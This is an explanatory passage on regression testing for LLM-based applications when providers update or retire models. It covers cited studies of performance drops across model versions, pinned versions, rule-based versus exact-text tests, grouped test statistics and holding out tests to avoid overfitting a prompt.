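Once a developer has fixed a failure, they can keep the test that found it as a regression test and repeat it after later changes to check that the fault hasn't returned. With LLM-based software, the change may come from the model's provider. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, used toxicity detection as a case study and warned that providers often update models without notice and retire old ones. They argued that ordinary regression testing doesn't suit this software,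 because outputs vary, small changes in wording matter and correctness is harder to define.

Later studies show that model updates do sometimes make an application worse. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, and found that performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases. Some of these drops are probably noise, since each task seems to have had only 100 test examples and a drop of a point or two could easily happen by chance. The large drops are more convincing. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements that the instruction didn't state, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

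A newer model isn't always better at a specific task, either. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) checked whether models keep the small tests that programmers write inside a Python function's documentation. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A developer who had tested only Haiku 3 would have had no reason to expect Haiku 3.5 to remove them.

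*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of Claude versions. Results were stable on the database and login tasks but varied more on tasks with structured output. Some versions returned empty data or added explanations to a reply that should have contained only code, and one wrote in the wrong programming language. In one case, code from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a sign of silent changes by the provider. Ordinary variation between runs could explain this just as well, and ten runs on each day would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

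Developers can avoid some unexpected changes by using a pinned model version, which the provider promises not to change, until a new version has passed the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of regression tests that runs whenever the model, the prompt template, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. A new filter or parser should trigger the tests too. The framework's tests check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and don't require the old and new versions to produce identical text.

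This choice largely determines which tests still work after an update. A test that compares a reply with a stored sentence will fail if the new model words it differently. A test of a rule, such as "the answer gives the correct closing time", remains valid. Tests found by searching against the old model lose much of their value, as trigger sequences do, so the tester has to repeat the search.

Results for groups of tests are also more reliable than results for single tests. *CASPER* (2026) automates Ma and colleagues' idea of tracking groups of related cases on which the model performs about equally well or badly. With 20 tests about opening times, each run ten times, the tester has 200 results per version. If failures rise from 10 in one version to 30 in the next, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, unless one or two tests account for most of the increase.

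If a developer keeps editing the instruction until all 200 tests pass, the instruction may work better on those tests than in real use. Setting aside 50 of the tests until the final check would reveal this, as long as the developer replaces any test used to make a correction.
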